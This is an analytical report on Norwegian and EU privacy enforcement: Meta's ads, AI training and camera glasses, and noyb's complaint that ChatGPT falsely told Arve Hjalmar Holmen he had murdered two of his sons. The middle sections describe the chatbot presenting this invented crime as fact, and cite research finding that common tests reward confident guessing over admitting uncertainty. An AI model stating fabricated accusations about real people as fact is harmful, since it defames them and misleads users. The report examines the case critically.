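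Meta replied that personalised ads keep its services open to everyone and support European businesses. It said advertisers earn more than €84 billion a year from its ads. It also cited studies showing that people prefer personalised ads, though Spilker and Reppen point out that current and former Meta employees carried out the research. If people do prefer these ads, Meta would have reason to expect most of them to consent when asked, so the preference doesn't justify charging those who refuse.

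The Norwegian, Dutch and Hamburg data protection authorities asked the EDPB for an opinion. In April 2024 the EDPB concluded that large platforms will in most cases not obtain valid consent if they offer only a choice between behavioural advertising and a fee. It advised them to consider adding a free option without behavioural advertising. The opinion did not order Meta to do anything, unlike the decision of October 2023.

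In November 2024, Meta cut the subscription price by 40% and added something close to a third option, free use with "less personalized ads". It chooses these ads based on what a person sees in the current session and a few details such as age, gender and location. Users who choose this option cannot skip some of the ads. The European consumer organisation BEUC said in January 2025 that the change did not solve the basic problems.

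By then the European Commission was also pursuing the matter under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition among the largest platforms in the EU and is not enforced by the Norwegian authority. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million over its original choice between paying and accepting full tracking. In December 2025 it announced that Meta had agreed to offer EU users a clearer choice, from January 2026, between sharing all their data for fully personalised ads and sharing less for more limited ones. The ads remain, but users who refuse full tracking no longer have to pay, which gives them considerably more choice than Meta offered before the Norwegian ban.

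### Training AI on users' posts

Meta's use of posts to train AI is a separate legal matter, although the company again relies on legitimate interest. In May 2024 Meta announced that it would train its models on European users' posts and photos. Spilker and Reppen write that massive protests by users forced it to back down, but only until June 2025. Regulators also contributed to the pause, which followed talks between Meta and the DPC. By then, noyb had filed complaints in 11 countries, including Norway.

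The DPC then asked the EDPB for a common position. In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB accepted that legitimate interest can be a basis for training AI models. The company must have a genuine interest and need the data to pursue it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest. In May 2025 the DPC let Meta train its AI on adults' public posts, after the company improved its notices and made it easier to object.

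Meta could thus rely on the same legal basis for AI training that the EU court had rejected for its ads. The two outcomes may be consistent, because the balance depends on what people can expect and how the use affects them. But someone who posted holiday pictures in 2012 could hardly have expected them to be used to train a language model, and objecting helps less once the training is over.

The Norwegian authority did not repeat its urgent ban and has worked mainly through the EDPB. Since the appeals board's ruling, it has been unable to enforce a temporary ban with a daily fine.

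### The AI glasses

Meta also sells glasses with a camera, microphones and an AI assistant that can answer questions about what the wearer is looking at. Unlike the wearer, people nearby cannot choose whether the glasses record them. A small light shows when the camera is on. In 2021, the Irish and Italian regulators questioned whether people would notice it. Meta then gave its next model a larger light and blocked recording when the wearer covers it, but these changes help only people who see the light and know what it means.

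Norwegian privacy law does not apply to people's use of data for purely personal or family purposes. The authority can check where a fixed camera points. In a case Personvernnemnda decided in 2024, the law no longer applied to a man's cameras once they stopped filming his neighbour's property. Camera glasses point wherever the wearer looks, so the same pair may fall outside the law at home and under it an hour later, and nobody can realistically inspect every pair.

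This helps explain why Coll went to Parliament in July 2026 with her proposal to halt sales, even though the minister, Karianne Tung, had already declined to look into a ban. The authority can ban a company's unlawful use of data, but a ban on selling a product is a different kind of measure. A temporary halt would at least have given the state time to find out how the existing rules apply. Without one, people will go on buying the glasses, and any later restriction will be harder to enforce.

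## The complaint over ChatGPT's false murder story, 2025 to 2026

The authority banned Meta's ads on its own initiative, but its best-known case about a language model came from a single user's complaint. In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The answer also correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

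Holmen wrote to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and received a template reply. noyb, which had also brought the first complaint about Meta's ads, then took up his case and complained to the Norwegian authority on 20 March 2025. In the complaint, noyb (2025) accuses OpenAI of breaching the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR. Under this principle, personal data must be accurate, and the controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data.

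OpenAI said it was still reviewing the complaint, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. It did not dispute that the story was false, but said the case concerned an older version of ChatGPT, which it had since improved by adding web search. It also said it was working to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact.

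### How a language model invents a crime

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, given the text so far. It learns which words are likely from a huge collection of text. Without a search tool, it does not look anything up, so it produces true and false sentences in the same way.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why some of the sentences will be false even if the training text contains no errors. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI. The paper compares generating text with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. It proves that a model fresh from its initial training will generate errors at a rate at least roughly twice that at which it missorts statements. Models sort well where there is a pattern to learn, but facts like birthdays have none. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear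 exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It seldom gets Einstein's wrong, because his appears many times.

Most facts about a private person rarely appear in training data. Few texts are likely to have mentioned Holmen before the complaint, so the model had little or nothing to base an answer on.

ChatGPT could still have replied that it did not know. Developers train models further after the initial stage, partly to reduce errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores better than one that answers "I don't know" when unsure. They propose stating in each question how confident the model must be to answer, and deducting points for errors. At a threshold of 90%, a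 correct answer would earn one point and a wrong one would lose nine, so guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

Researchers disagree about whether hallucinations are inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a model could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise say "I don't know". The two positions seem compatible if "I don't know" does not count as an error. This matters for the accuracy principle because OpenAI cannot promise a model that answers everything correctly but can probably train one to decline to answer more often.

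It is unclear why ChatGPT made up a murder. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* describes an earlier case in which ChatGPT called a court reporter a criminal because it mixed him up with the cases he had covered. Nobody has found such a link for Holmen. noyb told the BBC that Holmen had made several searches that day and received several different false stories, and that the earlier searches could have influenced the answer. A model continues the text of a conversation, so it can pick up details from earlier parts of it. The correct details may also have come from the training data, or from chance. noyb says that OpenAI does not answer requests for access to personal data, which makes it impossible for outsiders to check.

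### Blocking, correcting and retraining

ChatGPT no longer tells the story, as noyb acknowledges in its press release *AI hallucinations* (2025). When someone asks about a person, it now searches the web and uses the pages it finds to write its answer. This makes a repeat less likely, but it does not show what the model would write without those pages. Kalai and colleagues warn that search is not a complete solution, because the tests still reward guessing when a search finds nothing useful. Holmen is fairly well protected, since a search for his name presumably now finds news about the complaint, but a person whom no website mentions is less protected.

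OpenAI could go further in several ways. The simplest is to filter out certain answers, such as those about a particular name, without changing the model. This is quick, but the filter may also block answers about other people with the same name, and a differently worded question may get past it.

Correcting the model is harder because it has no entry for Holmen to edit. A developer can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on selected examples. This changes what the model is likely to write, but it is difficult to prove that no question will ever bring the story back. Fine-tuning can also have side effects. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which training models on new information first reduced hallucinations and later increased them.

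Retraining means building the model again from scratch. noyb says only this could make Holmen absolutely sure the story is gone, because OpenAI by default uses people's conversations as training data. That is a reasonable worry if his conversation has ended up in the data. But if the model made the story up when he asked, there is nothing to remove, and a new model could make up something else.

noyb does not actually ask for retraining. It wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. It also asks for a temporary restriction on OpenAI's use of his data during the investigation, and suggests a fine. The request for accurate results is a little odd, since a model would need more data about Holmen to describe him correctly. An answer that it has no information about him would be just as accurate and much better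 for his privacy.

### Is an invented story personal data?

noyb's argument depends on four claims: the story is Holmen's personal data, it is inaccurate, OpenAI is the controller, and a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes is no excuse. The inaccuracy is obvious, but the other claims need more examination.

In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Meyerdierks and Jansen (2026) argue that an invented statement about an identifiable person may or may not be personal data, depending on whether it appears factual or fictional. Meyerdierks is a partner at the law firm GSK Stockmann, and Jansen works on AI and privacy at Volkswagen. A fairy tale with Holmen as the hero might fall outside the GDPR. But ChatGPT's answer read like a summary of news reports, used his full name and got several details right, so it should easily count as personal data under this test.

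The GDPR's definition of personal data also favours noyb, because it does not require the information to be true. The duty to correct inaccurate data would make little sense if false information did not count as personal data.

Regulators have disagreed about whether the model itself contains personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority concluded that large language models do not store personal data, so people's rights under the GDPR do not apply to the model itself. The EDPB disagreed that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the same opinion in which it accepted legitimate interest as a possible basis for AI training. It wrote that regulators cannot always treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous. For a model to be anonymous, the likelihood must be insignificant both that someone could extract the data of people in the training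 set and that users would obtain such data through their questions, even by accident.

Regulators must apply this test case by case. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* counted 161 uses of "may" or "might" in the opinion and expected regulators to reach different conclusions.

The disagreement mainly affects the remedy. On Hamburg's view, Holmen could object to what ChatGPT wrote about him but could not demand changes to the model, so a block might be enough. noyb argues that the GDPR covers data inside a system as well as data shown to users, which would make a block insufficient. The EDPB's test supports noyb only partially, because it concerns data about people in the training set, which may have included Holmen's home town but presumably did not include the false murder story.

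### Responsibility and the disclaimer

OpenAI built the model, decided how to train it and runs the service, so it would struggle to deny that it is the controller. It could point out that Holmen's own prompt led to the text, but he had only asked ChatGPT who he was.

Courts have started to reject similar excuses in other areas of law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, reports that a Munich court treated the AI summaries in Google's search results as Google's own words and held the company liable for false claims in them. Cai (2026), in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, finds that courts in China, Germany and the United States increasingly hold AI providers responsible for managing the risk of hallucinations. Liability for a false claim differs from being a controller under the GDPR, but it would be strange if a company were responsible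 for its model's output in one area of law and not in the other.

ChatGPT displays the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." noyb's lawyers argue that a company cannot spread false information and then add a small note saying it may be untrue. This seems right. The same warning appears under every answer, so it does not help users tell false answers from true ones, and it neither erases nor corrects anything. It could still help OpenAI a little. Under the GDPR, accuracy is judged in light of what the data are for, and OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is a tool for generating text rather than a reference work. That argument weakened when the company added search to ChatGPT.

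A better point for OpenAI is that only Holmen is known to have received the answer. The complaint concerns harm that could follow if the story spread in his community, not harm that had already happened. The accuracy principle applies even if no one else read the text, but a regulator would probably consider the lack of known readers when deciding on a fine.

The case may therefore depend on what "every reasonable step" means for a language model. The law demands reasonable steps, not perfection, so noyb goes too far when it treats OpenAI's statement that its output may not accurately reflect real people as, in essence, an admission that it cannot comply. But it seems reasonable to expect a company to train its model to decline questions about people who hardly appear in its data, especially when the model might otherwise accuse one of them of a serious crime. It also seems reasonable to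 expect the company to examine an individual complaint and explain what it has done about it. The template reply is perhaps the weakest part of OpenAI's position, since a proper answer would have required no advance in AI.

### Norway or Ireland

noyb wanted the Norwegian authority to decide the case instead of the DPC, so it argued that OpenAI's Irish office was not a real centre of decisions. It directed the complaint at OpenAI OpCo, LLC in San Francisco and not at the subsidiary in Dublin. It wrote that the subsidiary was in a shared office building and that LinkedIn showed only 22 employees there, most of them in sales or customer service. In noyb's view this was "probably just a pro forma office", which let OpenAI benefit from the DPC's inaction while the Americans made the decisions about the model. Even if the Irish company shared in those decisions, noyb argued, it would only be a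 joint controller, and Holmen could choose which of the joint controllers to complain about.

Noyb had reason to ask where OpenAI makes its decisions, but it raised the question late. The DPC had recognised the Irish company as OpenAI's establishment on 15 February 2024, about six months before Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself. The right to choose between joint controllers also does not by itself determine which regulator handles the complaint.

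The Norwegian authority sent noyb updates on 22 April and 9 May 2025. By 30 June the DPC had become lead authority and had sent its own update. Noyb's log of the case has no later entry and still listed the complaint as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing. The Norwegian authority can no longer decide the case, but it can object when the DPC presents a draft decision.

### Italy's annulled fine and the wrong birth date

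Italy's case against OpenAI suggests what might have happened if Norway had kept the complaint. In March 2023 a security flaw let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, and the Italian regulator temporarily banned the service from using Italians' data. It suspended the ban in April but continued to investigate. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for several breaches, none of which concerned accuracy. Among other things, OpenAI had failed to report the incident and to show that it had identified a legal basis before training its models.

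On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the decision. Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Italian regulator should have handed the case to the DPC once the DPC had recognised OpenAI's Irish company. A pending case passes to the regulator of the country where the company is established, unless a final decision has already been adopted. The Italian regulator argued that it could still punish breaches that were complete before February 2024. The court disagreed, partly because a regulator would then have to examine the breaches to find out whether it had the power to examine them.

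The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. It also made no finding on why the company had set up its Irish subsidiary four days after the security incident, as PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) notes. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), other regulators with open investigations had already sent their files to Ireland.

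A Norwegian court would not have to follow the Rome court's judgment, but the judgment makes the transfer of Holmen's complaint look sensible. The exceptions that ADVANT Nctm describes would probably not have helped. A regulator can keep a complaint that substantially affects people only in its own country. The story was about one Norwegian, but an order to change the model would affect users everywhere. An urgent ban like the one against Meta would have been hard to justify because ChatGPT had already stopped producing the story.

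Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the Italian decision the only final enforcement action of its kind in Europe. noyb's first complaint about a ChatGPT hallucination, made in April 2024 over a public figure's wrong date of birth, had therefore not led to such an action by the time of the Rome judgment. OpenAI said it could not correct the date, only block it for certain prompts. The mistake was far less serious than the one about Holmen, but the complaint may be the better test of the accuracy principle, because web search and a newer model do not settle what OpenAI must do when someone asks for a correction.

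### What to expect from the DPC

noyb's description of the DPC as inactive is only partly fair. By July 2024 the DPC had imposed about €2.8 billion in fines, more than any other regulator under the GDPR. But noyb says that it had collected only 0.6% of its fines against large companies, and PPC Land reports that billions were under appeal.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) prefers to step in before an AI product is launched. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September, describes this supervision as a voluntary "quasi-regulatory sandbox", separate from formal inquiries. Between 2021 and 2025, the DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services in this way, from companies including OpenAI. The DPC says that most of this work ended in recommendations, but that it is also ready to intervene urgently when companies do not reduce the risks enough (Data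 Protection Commission, 2026).

The approach resembles the Norwegian sandbox on a much larger scale, though Norway publishes a report on each project. It may well prevent some harm, but it is less suited to helping someone a finished product has already called a murderer. The report's observations on AI cover transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, with no separate section on accuracy.

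The *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), dated 4 December, describes the same approach. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read. After talks with the DPC they committed not to, and the DPC said it would take further action if necessary. This is a real result, and it came faster than a formal decision would have. But the DPC can hardly resolve Holmen's complaint this way unless OpenAI offers something that satisfies him.

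The EU may also change the GDPR before the DPC decides. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that include a new article on the use of personal data for AI. In September 2026 noyb published a leaked draft from the Irish presidency of the Council, where the member states negotiate. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), the draft would automatically give companies a legitimate interest in using personal data to train or operate AI. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, called this "digital expropriation". The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) reported similar warnings from campaigners.

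This is a campaign group's reading of a draft that may still change. Even on that reading, the article covers the legal basis for using data, not whether the data are accurate. It could make it harder for people to keep their data out of a model, but it would not give OpenAI an answer to Holmen's complaint.
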